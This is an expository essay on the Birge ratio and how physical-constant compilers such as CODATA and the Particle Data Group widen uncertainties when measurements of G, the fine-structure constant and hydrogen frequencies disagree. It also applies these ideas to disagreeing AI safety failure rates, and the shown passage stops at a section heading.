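# The Birge ratio and the reporting of AI safety measurements that disagree

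## What does it mean for measurements to disagree more than their error bars allow?

The Birge ratio compares the actual scatter of a set of measurements with the scatter expected if their stated uncertainties are right. It is named after Raymond T. Birge, an American physicist who proposed the test behind it in 1932. Physicists use it when several laboratories have measured the same quantity and their values lie too far apart for all of the stated uncertainties to be right. They often then multiply every uncertainty by a common factor large enough to account for the scatter.

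Measurements of the gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity in Newton's law, are a notorious example. Physicists have measured G for more than two centuries, and they used seven different methods between 1982 and 2014. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, describes results that spread far more widely than the uncertainty of any single experiment would suggest. It quotes a 2017 review by the physicists Christian Rothleitner and Stephan Schlamminger, who remarked that the data would be perfectly consistent if the true uncertainties were five times as large as reported.

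### What an error bar means

In metrology, the measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. The more precise the measurement, the more precisely the measurand has to be defined. The standard international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) gives the example of a steel bar nominally one metre long. Someone measuring its length to the nearest millimetre can ignore temperature, but someone measuring to the nearest micrometre needs a definition that specifies temperature and pressure, because three degrees of warming lengthen the bar by roughly 35 micrometres.

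A complete result has a value and an uncertainty. The standard uncertainty, u, is the likely size of the error, expressed as one standard deviation. *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1994), written for the US national measurement institute, gives the example of a nominal 100 g mass measured as 100.02147 g with a standard uncertainty of 0.35 mg. If the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the true mass lies within 0.35 mg of that value with about 68% confidence, and within 0.70 mg with about 95%. Error bars on a graph may show either interval, so a reader has to know which.

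Suppose another laboratory weighs the same object, states the same uncertainty and reports a value 2 mg higher. Independent uncertainties combine by their squares, so the difference between the two results has a standard uncertainty of about 0.5 mg, and the 2 mg gap is four times that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in ten thousand comparisons. A gap of 1 mg would be much less alarming, since chance produces a difference of at least two standard uncertainties about once in twenty comparisons. The threshold for disagreement is a convention. *Metrological compatibility of measurement results* (2021), from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, sets it at "some chosen multiple" of the standard uncertainty of the difference, and the usual choice is two.

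A stated uncertainty may not cover every source of error. Random error varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next, and averaging reduces it. If single weighings scatter by 1 mg, random error contributes a standard uncertainty of only 0.1 mg to the mean of a hundred. Systematic error, which JCGM defines as the component that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements, does not average away. If a balance reads 2 mg too high, the mean of a hundred weighings will also be 2 mg too high. Laboratories correct for the systematic errors they recognise and include in u an allowance for imperfect correction, but they can do neither for an effect that nobody has thought of.

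Physicists commonly combine several results by taking a weighted mean, in which each result counts in proportion to 1/u². If one result is 10 with a standard uncertainty of 1, and another is 13 with a standard uncertainty of 2, the first counts four times as much as the second. The weighted mean is then 10.6, with a standard uncertainty of 0.9. That uncertainty depends only on the two stated uncertainties. If the second result had been 30, the mean would have been 14, but its standard uncertainty would still have been 0.9. A compiler who wants the uncertainty to reflect how badly the results disagree has to add a further step.

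The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one result makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. If two laboratories calibrate their balances against the same reference mass, and that mass is 2 mg heavier than its certificate states, both will report values 2 mg too low. Comparing their results cannot reveal this shared error, because it shifts both by the same amount.

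Uncertainties are calibrated when their intervals contain the true value as often as they claim to. Out of 100 results published with 95% intervals, about 95 should turn out to contain the truth. If only 70 do, the uncertainties were too small, however carefully each laboratory worked them out. (Laboratories also speak of calibrating an instrument, which means checking it against a standard.)

### Two explanations for too much scatter

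When results scatter more than chance can plausibly explain, either the laboratories understated their uncertainties or they did not all measure the same thing. In statistical terms, Kacker, Kessel and Sommer (2010) write in *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide to the Expression*, either the variances (squared standard deviations) are larger than stated or the results do not share one expected value. IUPAC likewise says that when one result does not fit the others, its stated uncertainty may have been too small, or the quantity may have changed between measurements.

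The two explanations call for different remedies, although the scatter looks the same under either. Two laboratories might each measure the steel bar to within a micrometre, one in a room three degrees warmer than the other, and report lengths 35 micrometres apart. Both may be right. Widening their error bars until they overlap would make the results compatible but hide the useful fact that the length depends on temperature, which nobody specified. If instead both had worked at the same temperature and one had overlooked a flaw in its apparatus, that laboratory's stated uncertainty would have been too small, and a wider one would be more accurate.

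Rothleitner and Schlamminger list three possible explanations for the disagreement over G: an unknown bias in some or all experiments, uncertainties that are too small, and new physics. An unrecognised bias also means that the uncertainty was understated, since the published figure didn't allow for it. New physics, which they consider the least probable, would mean that the experiments were not all measuring one constant in the way everyone had assumed.

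Kacker and colleagues question whether Birge's test suits modern uncertainties. The test treats u as the spread to expect if a laboratory repeated its measurement, but u today also includes judgements about systematic effects, and in the best laboratories random effects make up only a small part of it. They prefer to compare results in pairs, as IUPAC's definition does. Their objection is fair as a point about interpretation, but it gives little reason to accept a set of discordant results as consistent, because by their own account the pairwise comparison does not conflict with Birge's test applied to the same pair.

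### Birge's surveys and CODATA

Birge joined the physics department at Berkeley in 1918 and chaired it from the early 1930s until 1955. In the 1920s physicists were using many different values for the same constants, and their choice sometimes depended on their country. Birge reviewed the published measurements of constants from the speed of light to Planck's constant, reworked other people's raw data where he thought it necessary, and published his recommended values in 1929. He openly criticized the work he surveyed, and Helmholz writes in *Raymond Thayer Birge* that Birge said he might have no friends left once the survey was out.

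Unusually, he also attached an error estimate to his values, even where he admitted the estimate was "almost a pure guess". Most of these estimates were probable errors. A probable error gives an interval with an even chance of containing the true value, and multiplying it by 1.48 gives a standard uncertainty.

Birge's treatment of the speed of light shows how he worked. Albert Michelson had found 299,796 ± 4 km/s using a rotating mirror. Jean Mercier had found 299,700 ± 30 by timing electric waves along a wire, and Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey had derived 299,710 ± 30 from electrical measurements. Michelson's value looked like the outlier. But Rosa and Dorsey had used the international ohm, a unit of resistance that needed converting, and the conversion raised their value to 299,790. Widening the error bars would not have revealed this mistake. Birge also judged that their ± 30 was a maximum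 error and replaced it with a probable error of 10. Mercier's value was now the outlier, and Birge recommended Michelson's value alone.

By 1941 Birge preferred to average. He took the weighted mean of eight results that six investigators had obtained by four quite different methods, and got 299,776 ± 4 km/s. The eight results agreed well with one another, and Birge hoped that the value had at last settled down. But the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s, which has been exact since 1983 because it now defines the metre. The 1941 average was about 16 km/s too low, an error of four times its probable error and nearly three standard uncertainties. The 1929 value, from a single experiment, had been within its stated error, though with some luck, since Birge later found mistakes in Michelson's corrections.

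Birge's colleague Ernest Lawrence suggested how so many careful people could err in the same direction. An experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for faults in the apparatus, and stops looking once the result comes close to that value. Such results are not independent. Birge's 1932 test detects too much scatter, so it would not have flagged eight results that agreed.

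A committee eventually took over this work. CODATA, the Committee on Data of the International Science Council, dates from 1966, and NIST gives 1969 as the founding year of its Task Group on Fundamental Constants. The group publishes the recommended values of the physical constants used worldwide, and has revised them every four years since 1998. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2022 revision and traces the series back to Birge's survey. Some data still disagree. For 29 measured frequencies of hydrogen and deuterium, Mohr and colleagues multiplied every uncertainty by the same number, which they call an expansion factor.

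### Failure rates of AI models

People who test AI models for safety have a similar problem and less practice in handling it. In a typical test, they give a model hundreds or thousands of cases, such as requests for help with a crime or office tasks that offer a chance to cheat. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the model behaves in a way defined as unsafe, so 50 failures in 1,000 cases is a rate of 5%. AI developers, outside evaluators and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute publish these rates.

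A person, a program or another AI model has to decide whether each answer counts as a failure, and these graders differ. If 40 of the 1,000 answers are borderline, for example because the model refused and then gave half of the help anyway, a strict grader will report a failure rate of 9% where a lenient one reports 5%.

The grader is one part of the test setup, which also includes the prompts, the tools the model may use, the safeguards in force and the number of attempts. The number of attempts alone can change a failure rate greatly. If a model has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt at every case, and the attempts are independent, it will fail at least once in ten attempts on about 40% of the cases.

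For 50 failures in 1,000 cases, the standard uncertainty of the failure rate is about 0.7 percentage points. This covers only sampling error, which is how much the rate would typically change if the evaluator drew another 1,000 cases from the same source and kept everything else the same. It does not account for the effect of using a different grader or prompt.

Suppose one evaluator reports a failure rate of 5% and another reports 9%, each from 1,000 cases. The gap is about three and a half times its standard uncertainty, far too large for chance. A physicist might average the two and widen the error bar, which would be reasonable if both evaluators had tried to measure the same thing and each had missed some source of error. But if one of them allowed the model more attempts, the two rates measure different things, and their weighted average of about 6.5% describes neither setup. Two evaluators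 can also agree and both be wrong. If they rely on the same AI grader, and it overlooks a third of all failures, both will report about 4% for a model whose true rate is 6%, and their agreement will seem to confirm the result.

When measurements disagree by more than their stated uncertainties allow, does multiplying those uncertainties by the same factor make them trustworthy? Should AI developers follow a similar rule when they publish safety results, if the evaluators may have measured different things or made the same mistake?

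## How is the Birge ratio calculated, and what does it change?

Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, measure the same quantity and report 100, 104 and 112, with standard uncertainties of 2, 2 and 4. The results from A and C differ by 12, which is about 2.7 times the standard uncertainty of that difference. A compiler can use the Birge ratio to combine the three results into one value whose uncertainty reflects this disagreement.

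### The calculation

The compiler first calculates a weighted mean, giving each value a weight of 1/u², where u is its standard uncertainty. The weights here are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0625. The compiler multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the weights, which gives 58/0.5625, or 103.1. The standard uncertainty of that mean is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights, or 1.33.

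The next step measures the scatter. Each result's distance from the mean, divided by its own uncertainty, is its normalized residual, and the squares of these residuals add up to chi-squared (χ²). For the three laboratories χ² is 7.56. The compiler then divides χ² by the degrees of freedom, the number of results minus the number of quantities fitted to them. One mean fitted to n results leaves n − 1, so the Birge ratio is

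R = √(χ²/(n − 1)) = √(7.56/2) = 1.94.

Because R exceeds 1, the compiler multiplies every stated uncertainty by it.

| | Value | Stated u | Weight | Normalized residual | Squared | Widened u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 0.25 | −1.56 | 2.42 | 3.89 |
| B | 104 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 3.89 |
| C | 112 | 4 | 0.0625 | 2.22 | 4.94 | 7.77 |
| Weighted mean | 103.1 | 1.33 | | | χ² = 7.56 | 2.59 |

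Taylor (1982), in *Numerical Comparisons of Several Algorithms for Treating Inconsistent Data*, describes the last step as a second adjustment, in which the compiler repeats the whole calculation with the widened uncertainties. The mean is still 103.1, because every weight has shrunk by the same factor, R², and a weighted mean depends only on the ratios between weights. The uncertainty of the mean grows by the factor R, from 1.33 to 2.59. The interval of one standard uncertainty now runs from 100.5 to 105.7 instead of from 101.8 to 104.4, and χ² is exactly 2. The second run is unnecessary in practice, since multiplying 1.33 by 1.94 gives the same uncertainty.

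Anyone who knows R can also undo the widening by dividing the widened uncertainty by R, so it helps to publish R with the result. *171Yb Reference Data* (2025), a compilation of the properties of one isotope of ytterbium, does this whenever R exceeds 1.

Many physicists report R², or χ²/(n − 1), under the name reduced chi-squared, and *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) calls R² the Birge ratio. An R² of 4 means that uncertainties should double, not quadruple. R also has to be calculated from standard uncertainties. If the ±2, ±2 and ±4 above were 95% intervals, the standard uncertainties would be about half as large and R about twice as large.

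### Why χ² should come to about n − 1

A result's standard uncertainty u is a standard deviation, so if u is correct, its squared error divided by u² averages 1. For n results, the sum of these ratios averages n. The true value is unknown, though, so the compiler has to measure distances from the weighted mean instead. Because that mean is calculated from the results, they lie closer to it, on the whole, than to the true value.

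The size of the effect follows from an identity. Write μ for the true value and x̄ for the weighted mean. Then

Σw(x − μ)² = Σw(x − x̄)² + (x̄ − μ)²Σw.

The left side averages n. The last term averages 1, because it is the squared error of the mean divided by the mean's variance, 1/Σw. The middle term, χ², therefore averages n − 1. If the true value in the example were 105, the left side would be 9.56, with 7.56 from χ² and 2.0 from the error of the mean.

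The correction is much older than Birge's test. Deming and Birge credited it to the astronomer Friedrich Bessel in *On the Statistical Theory of Errors* (1934), but in notes of 1937 they decided that Gauss or his pupil Encke had more likely been the first to see the need for it. Each additional quantity fitted to the data reduces the degrees of freedom by one, so a compiler who fits four constants to twenty measurements should expect a χ² of about 16.

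*Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) objects that the usual derivation applies to true errors, which analysts almost never know, and that χ² may not behave the same way when it is calculated from distances to a fitted curve. The identity above resolves this objection exactly for a weighted mean, but it has no exact counterpart for curves that depend on their parameters in more complicated ways. *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared* (2010) lists estimating the degrees of freedom as one of the two major problems with reduced χ².

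### The model behind a common factor

The argument so far assumes only independent errors and correct uncertainties. Multiplying every uncertainty by R because χ² is too large requires a stronger model, which statisticians call a location-scale model. It assumes that there is one true value, that each laboratory's error is independent and normally distributed, and that the real standard deviation of each result is λu, where λ is an unknown number shared by all the results.

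R is a natural estimate of λ because multiplying every uncertainty by R brings χ² to its expected value. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) describes this as a method-of-moments estimate. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) reaches the same estimate by a different route, using 17 measured values of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. No single value was an extreme outlier, but χ² was 85.69 where 16 was expected, so R was 2.31. If all 17 uncertainties were wrong by one common factor, the most probable value of that factor was R.

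The *Review of Particle Physics*, a compilation of measured particle properties from the Particle Data Group (PDG), explains the reasoning behind the common factor. A large χ² probably means that at least one experiment has underestimated its error. Since the compilers cannot tell which one, they assume that all of them have, by the same factor. Few physicists would defend this assumption as a literal description of how laboratories go wrong.

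Scaling every uncertainty by the same factor has a drawback. As Taylor points out, a result that fits well and has a firmly established uncertainty is treated the same as a discrepant result with a doubtful one. Laboratory B's result differs from the mean by less than half its stated uncertainty, while Laboratory C's alone contributes about two thirds of χ², yet the uncertainties of both nearly double.

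Leaving the mean unchanged can be a more serious problem, because multiplying all uncertainties by one number cannot reduce the influence of a result that is both precise and wrong. Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, tested the rule on simulated measurements of a quantity whose true value was 1. When they added a random bias to every point, R was 3.4 and the mean was 1.041. The rule increased the uncertainty from 0.022 to 0.076, enough to cover the error. They then took unbiased points and added one outlier at 1.5 with a stated uncertainty one third that of the other points. The outlier had nearly a third of the total weight and moved the mean to 1.166. R was 2.9 and the widened uncertainty was 0.054, which left the mean three standard uncertainties from the true value.

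The assumption of a single true value can also fail. Varriano and Detwiler (2026) discuss an example in *An improved statistical treatment for radioassay-based background projection incorporating part-to-part variation*. Physicists measure the radioactivity of a few detector parts to predict the total for all of them, and some have averaged the results and widened the uncertainty by a factor of R. But machining or handling can contaminate nominally identical parts by different amounts. The total then depends on how much the parts vary, which this method does not estimate.

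### Two results

When there are only two results, with equal uncertainty u and a gap d between them, the mean lies halfway, so each result is d/2 from it, χ² is d²/(2u²), and R is d/(u√2). Before widening, the uncertainty of the mean is u/√2. Multiplying that by R gives d/2, which does not depend on u.

For A and B alone, the mean is 102 and R is 1.41, so the uncertainty of the mean rises from 1.41 to 2, which is half the gap between the two results. If both laboratories had claimed an uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 2, R would have been 14 and the final uncertainty would still have been 2. When two equally precise results disagree enough for the rule to apply, the final uncertainty doesn't depend on the precision the laboratories claimed. PDG notes that this remains roughly true when some less accurate results are included.

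The widened interval then runs exactly from one result to the other. If the stated uncertainties are far too small, so that the rule almost always applies, this interval contains the true value only when one laboratory's result is too high and the other's is too low. With independent errors, that happens half the time, but an interval of one standard uncertainty should contain the true value 68% of the time. So even where the model holds, the rule widens the interval too little for a pair of results. Some Bayesian versions use a larger factor when there are few results.

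### How much R varies by chance

R is estimated from only a few measurements, so it varies by chance. If the errors are normal and the stated uncertainties are exactly right, (n − 1)R² follows a chi-squared distribution, which I used to calculate the percentages below.

| Number of results | Chance that R exceeds 1 | Chance that R exceeds 1.5 | Value that R exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
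| 2 | 32% | 13% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 37% | 11% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 41% | 6% | 1.54 |
| 11 | 44% | 1.3% | 1.35 |
| 21 | 46% | 0.1% | 1.25 |

An R above 1 therefore does not by itself indicate a problem. As the number of results grows, values above 1 become slightly more common, approaching half of all cases, but values far above 1 become rare. *A Lecture on the Evaluation of Atomic Masses* (Audi, 2000) gives the typical spread of R around 1 for n results as 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 0.22 for eleven results and 0.05 for two hundred. The approximation is poor for two or three results.

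Compilers widen the published uncertainty when R is above 1 but leave it unchanged when R is below 1, so chance fluctuations can only increase it. Even when three laboratories all report correct uncertainties, the published uncertainty grows by 14% on average. In Trassinelli and Maxton's simulation of consistent data, R came out at 1.1 by chance, which raised the uncertainty from 0.022 to 0.025. These increases are small enough to accept for the sake of caution.

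Failing to detect understated uncertainties is more serious. If all three laboratories had understated their uncertainties by a factor of two, R would still fall below 1 about 22% of the time, and the compiler would change nothing. The R of 1.94 in the example is also a noisy estimate of the true factor λ, whose 90% confidence interval under the model runs from 1.1 to 8.6. The widened uncertainty of 2.59 is a reasonable single estimate, but three results are too few to justify quoting it to three figures.

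R can also be high because the laboratories estimated their uncertainties from too few readings. *Chi-squared Test for Binned, Gaussian Samples* (2019) shows that, for groups of repeated measurements, this increases both the average of reduced chi-squared and its spread. If each laboratory took only five readings and used their scatter to set u, the squared ratio of error to uncertainty would average 2 instead of 1. Across many such laboratories, R would be about 1.4 even if none of them had overlooked a source of error.

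### Testing whether the scatter is too large

Birge's test is based on the probability that chance alone would produce a χ² at least as large as the observed one. In Kacker and colleagues' version, the hypothesis is that the real variances are no larger than the stated ones. The analyst looks up the probability in the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and rejects the hypothesis if the probability is below some threshold, often 5%.

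For three results, the probability is e raised to the power −χ²/2. With χ² at 7.56 it is 2.3%, so the results from the laboratories in the example fail the test at the 5% level. A and B on their own, with an R of 1.41, would pass easily, because two results with correct uncertainties disagree by at least that much about 16% of the time. The 2.3% is the probability of seeing at least this much scatter if the stated uncertainties are right, not the probability that they are right.

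The same R can be weak or overwhelming evidence, depending on the number of results. An R of 2.31 would arise by chance about once in 200 cases with three laboratories, but less than once in ten billion with the 17 Planck constant values.

Passing the test means little when there are few results. If three laboratories have all understated their uncertainties by a factor of two, a test at the 5% level will detect this only 47% of the time. With thousands of data points, the test detects even a trivial understatement. *Statistical Error analysis of Nucleon-Nucleon phenomenological potentials* (2014) considers fits to about 8,000 measurements of how protons and neutrons scatter off one another. With that many, reduced chi-squared should be close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a value of 1.2 would be more than twelve standard deviations too high. Yet correcting for it would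 widen the error bars by only about 10%, which the paper treats as perfectly tolerable.

Compilers therefore have to choose whether to widen uncertainties whenever R exceeds 1 or only when the excess is too large to attribute to chance. The nucleon paper considers rescaling only when reduced chi-squared falls outside its expected range, 1 ± √(2/(n − 1)), while PDG's rule has no such threshold. A threshold avoids needless widening when the stated uncertainties are correct, but it also creates a jump in the reported uncertainty. With a 5% threshold, three results with an R of 1.72 would keep their stated uncertainties, and three with an R of 1.74 would have them widened by 74%. For small sets, the rule without a threshold seems the better choice, because the test so often fails to detect understated uncertainties and unnecessary widening averages only 14%.

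### When R is below 1

Multiplying the uncertainties by R would shrink them whenever R fell below 1. Most compilers set the factor to 1 in that case, a rule that Varriano and Detwiler write as max(1, R). Otherwise, if two laboratories happened to report the same value, R would be zero, and so would the uncertainty of their mean, however crude the measurements.

Low values are also common by chance. With three results and correct uncertainties, R falls below 0.5 about 22% of the time. A compiler who shrank the error bars in those cases would more than halve them, even though they were already correct. Experience also suggests that laboratories are more likely to claim too much precision than too little. *Determination of the masses and decay widths of the scalar-isoscalar and vector-isovector* (2020), which corrects its fitted uncertainties only when they look too small, remarks that physicists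 compete in a setting where small error bars earn respect.

With more results, a low R needs explaining, because eleven correct and independent results would give an R below 0.5 less than 1% of the time. Kacker and colleagues note that an R² well below 1 may mean that the stated variances are too large, and they criticize Birge's test because it can detect only excess scatter. Laboratories may, for instance, have quoted maximum errors as standard uncertainties, as Birge thought Rosa and Dorsey had done. Alternatively, the results may not be independent, as Lawrence's remark suggests of the speed-of-light values that Birge averaged in 1941. In that case the stated uncertainty of the mean may be far too small even though R is low, so a compiler should at least not reduce it.

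## What do the compilers of physical constants do when their data disagree?

When results disagree, CODATA and the Particle Data Group (PDG) both multiply the stated uncertainties by a common factor. PDG uses the Birge ratio, R, as its factor. CODATA calculates R only to check how well the data agree. The worst result determines CODATA's factor, which is large enough to bring every normalized residual down to 2 or less. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) describes both organizations as using Birge's approach, which is a common simplification.

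### Halving the largest residual

In the example of Laboratories A, B and C, only C's normalized residual, 2.22, exceeds CODATA's limit of 2. Multiplying the uncertainties by 1.11 would bring it down to 2 and raise the uncertainty of the mean from 1.33 to 1.48, whereas Birge's factor of 1.94 raises that uncertainty to 2.59. With CODATA's factor, R would still be 1.75, and chance would produce that much scatter slightly less than 5% of the time.

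R depends on all the residuals, while CODATA's factor depends only on the largest. No residual can exceed the square root of χ², which is R√(n − 1), so half the largest residual is at most R√(n − 1)/2. With five or fewer results, this bound is at most R. With more, a single extreme result can push CODATA's factor above R.

The criteria differ most for two equally precise results. Birge's rule gives their mean an uncertainty of half the distance between them. CODATA's criterion widens the uncertainties until each result is within two of its own standard uncertainties of the mean, so the uncertainty of the mean is only 18% of that distance. The results then still differ by 2.8 times the standard uncertainty of their difference, which exceeds the usual threshold of two for disagreement.

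### Sixteen measurements of G

No equation in CODATA's adjustment relates G to the other constants, so the compilers calculate its weighted mean separately. They had no new competitive measurement for the 2022 adjustment, so they reused the 16 results from 2018. Twelve of these came from torsion balances, in which a suspended body twists a thin fibre or strip as heavy masses attract it. The other four came from experiments with hanging masses, a weighing balance or falling atoms. The table gives G in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with residuals from Merkatas and colleagues.

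| Laboratory and year | G | Stated u | Normalized residual | Residual after widening by 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 1982 | 6.67248 | 0.00043 | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| TR&D (Moscow), 1996 | 6.6729 | 0.0005 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| Los Alamos, 1997 | 6.67398 | 0.00070 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| University of Washington, 2000 | 6.674255 | 0.000092 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| BIPM, 2001 | 6.67559 | 0.00027 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Wuppertal, 2002 | 6.67422 | 0.00098 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
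| MSL (New Zealand), 2003 | 6.67387 | 0.00027 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| HUST (Wuhan), 2005 | 6.67222 | 0.00087 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| Zurich, 2006 | 6.67425 | 0.00012 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| HUST, 2009 | 6.67349 | 0.00018 | −4.4 | −1.1 |
| BIPM, 2014 | 6.67554 | 0.00016 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| LENS (Florence), 2014 | 6.67191 | 0.00099 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| UC Irvine, 2014 | 6.67435 | 0.00013 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| HUST, 2018, swing time | 6.674184 | 0.000078 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
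| HUST, 2018, feedback | 6.674484 | 0.000077 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| JILA (Colorado), 2018 | 6.67260 | 0.00025 | −6.8 | −1.7 |

Nine of the sixteen results lie more than two stated uncertainties from the mean. The two largest residuals, 7.75 for the 2014 result from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) and −6.80 for the JILA result, account for more than half of χ². Even the two most precise results, which HUST obtained by two methods, differ by 2.7 times the standard uncertainty of their difference.

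Mohr and colleagues multiplied all sixteen uncertainties by 3.9, which is half of 7.75, rounded up. This reduced χ² to 12.9 on 15 degrees of freedom and R to 0.93. The recommended value is 6.67430(15), where (15) means a standard uncertainty of 0.00015. Without the multiplication, the uncertainty would have been about 0.00004.

Merkatas and colleagues calculated that R was 3.6 before any widening, and *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026) gives 3.612 for the same data. Using R as the factor would have left the recommended value unchanged and made its uncertainty about 0.00014, so the choice between the two criteria hardly matters here. Merkatas and colleagues also tried two other ways of setting the factor. The smallest factor that would let the data pass a chi-squared test at the 5% level is 2.8, and the factor that makes the data most probable is 3.5, with a 95%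 interval from 2.2 to 4.6 that contains all four factors.

In 2010 the choice of criterion mattered far more. CODATA had 11 values of G with an R of about 4.6. The largest residual was −10.8, so the usual limit would have required multiplying the uncertainties by 5.4, but Mohr and colleagues multiplied them by 14. They cited the historic difficulty of measuring G and the lack of any apparent fault in the 11 results except their disagreement. They chose a factor large enough that the lowest and highest values differed from the recommended value by about twice its uncertainty. This reduced R to only 0.33.

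CODATA returned to its usual criterion in 2014. The relative uncertainty of G fell by a factor of about 5.5, from about 120 parts per million in the 2010 adjustment to 22 in the 2018 and 2022 adjustments. New and corrected measurements account for a factor of about 2.1, and the change of criterion accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.6. Someone comparing only the published uncertainties would therefore overestimate how much the experiments had improved.

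The two criteria also respond differently to new data. Rothleitner and Schlamminger, quoted by Merkatas and colleagues, estimated that 13 more experiments with results close to the current mean would reduce R by a factor of 1.4, and that this could take another 30 years. CODATA's factor would hardly change, because the 2014 BIPM result would be just as far from the mean. Lowering it would require correcting or removing the most discrepant results. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026) calls the situation "very dissatisfactory", citing both the low accuracy of G and the size of the factor.

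### The objection to a limit of 2

Merkatas and colleagues argue that the limit is too strict. Suppose 16 laboratories all state correct uncertainties and their errors follow the normal distribution. Each result has about a 4.6% chance of lying more than two standard uncertainties from the true value, so there is a 53% chance that at least one will. With 100 such results, the chance is 99%. When this happens, applying CODATA's criterion would widen uncertainties that were already correct.

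The objection is correct, but the harm is small for sets of about 16 results. Birge's rule without a threshold would also widen such a set about 45% of the time. When the largest of 16 sound residuals exceeds 2, it is more often than not below 2.4, so the uncertainties widen by less than 20%. The objection is stronger for large sets. Among 100 sound results the largest residual is typically about 2.7, so CODATA's criterion would widen every uncertainty by about 35%, whereas R would usually be within 10% of 1.

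Merkatas and colleagues also raise what they call a minor issue. CODATA divides each result's distance from the mean by the result's own uncertainty. But the result helped to determine the mean, so the correct divisor is the uncertainty of the distance, which is slightly smaller. Using this divisor for G raises the largest residual only from 7.8 to 8.0. The change matters more in small sets. Laboratory C's residual would rise from 2.22 to 2.36, and CODATA's factor from 1.11 to 1.18.

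Mohr and colleagues justify the limit by precedent, calling it a "long-established requirement" of CODATA adjustments. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* adds that a residual of 2 corresponds roughly to the edge of a 95% interval. That is a reasonable standard for one result chosen in advance, but a weak reason to apply the limit to the largest of sixteen residuals. The rest of the 2022 adjustment, in which CODATA fits many constants at once, provides a better argument for looking at individual residuals.

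### The other constants

Equations link most of the other constants, so a new measurement of one can change the recommended values of several. The 2022 adjustment used 133 input data to determine 79 adjusted constants, which left 54 degrees of freedom. The input data include measurements and allowances for error in theoretical calculations. With the stated uncertainties, χ² was 109.6 and the Birge ratio R was 1.42. The probability of getting a χ² at least that large by chance was 0.001%.

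Eight of the 133 data had residuals above 2 and accounted for about 70% of χ². Six were transition frequencies, the frequencies of light at which hydrogen or deuterium atoms move between energy levels. The other two were measurements of the ratio of the Planck constant to the mass of an atom, one for rubidium and one for caesium. Physicists use this ratio to calculate the fine-structure constant, α, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. The caesium measurement had the largest residual, 4.7.

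Multiplying all 133 uncertainties by 1.42 would have brought χ² down to 54, exactly what chance predicts on average. But it would have left the caesium residual at 3.3, and it would have widened many data that showed no inconsistency, such as the measured spacings of atoms in silicon crystals. Mohr and colleagues instead widened two groups of data:

- They multiplied 60 uncertainties by 1.7. These belonged to all 29 hydrogen and deuterium frequencies, 25 allowances for error in the theory of those frequencies, and six data on atoms in which a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, replaces the electron.
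- They multiplied the uncertainties of the six data that determine α by 2.5.

This reduced χ² to 44.2 and R to 0.90, and the probability of a χ² at least that large rose to 83%.

CODATA widened the uncertainties of all 29 frequencies, although only six disagreed with the fit. Widening only those six would have reduced their influence relative to the other 23, as if the compilers had established that the six were wrong. Using one factor for all 29 preserves their relative weights and the correlations between them. The reasoning resembles PDG's, but CODATA applies it only within a group of related data.

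Widening by group has a drawback. Of the six discordant frequencies, four each contribute less than 0.1% to their own adjusted values, a fifth contributes about 0.3% and the sixth 1.8%. These six have almost no effect on the fitted values, yet because of them the uncertainties of some 60 data are multiplied by 1.7. This increases the uncertainties of the proton and deuteron radii and of the Rydberg constant, which sets the scale of atomic energy levels. Mohr and colleagues call the situation "problematic".

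In some past adjustments, CODATA dropped data that contributed less than 1%. That rule would have removed five of the six frequencies and six of the sixteen values of G. This time Mohr and colleagues kept them because the data disagreed significantly and they wanted the recommended values to reflect all the relevant evidence. The newest of the six frequencies, published in 2022, had a residual of 3.4, which they think may indicate unrecognised systematic effects in such experiments. Keeping the data seems the better choice, because dropping the discordant frequencies would have made the uncertainties smaller by removing evidence that something was wrong.

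For α, CODATA's limit may be too lenient. Three experiments provide most of the information, and their values for 1/α all begin 137.035999. The next three digits, with uncertainties in brackets, are 046(27) from Berkeley, 206(11) from a laboratory in Paris and 166(15) from Northwestern University. Their weighted mean ends in 178, and multiplying its uncertainty by 2.5 gives 21. But R for these three values is 3.9, so Birge's rule would have given 33.

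| Data | Number of results | R | Half the largest residual | CODATA's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories A, B and C | 3 | 1.94 | 1.11 | |
| 1/α, 2022 | 3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| G, 2010 | 11 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 14 |
| G, 2022 | 16 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A limit on individual residuals can also miss a disagreement between two groups of data. Measurements on ordinary hydrogen and deuterium give a proton radius of about 0.853 femtometres, and those on muonic atoms give 0.841. Even in the final adjustment, where every residual is within the limit, the two radii are 2.8 standard uncertainties apart.

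### Correcting, replacing and omitting data

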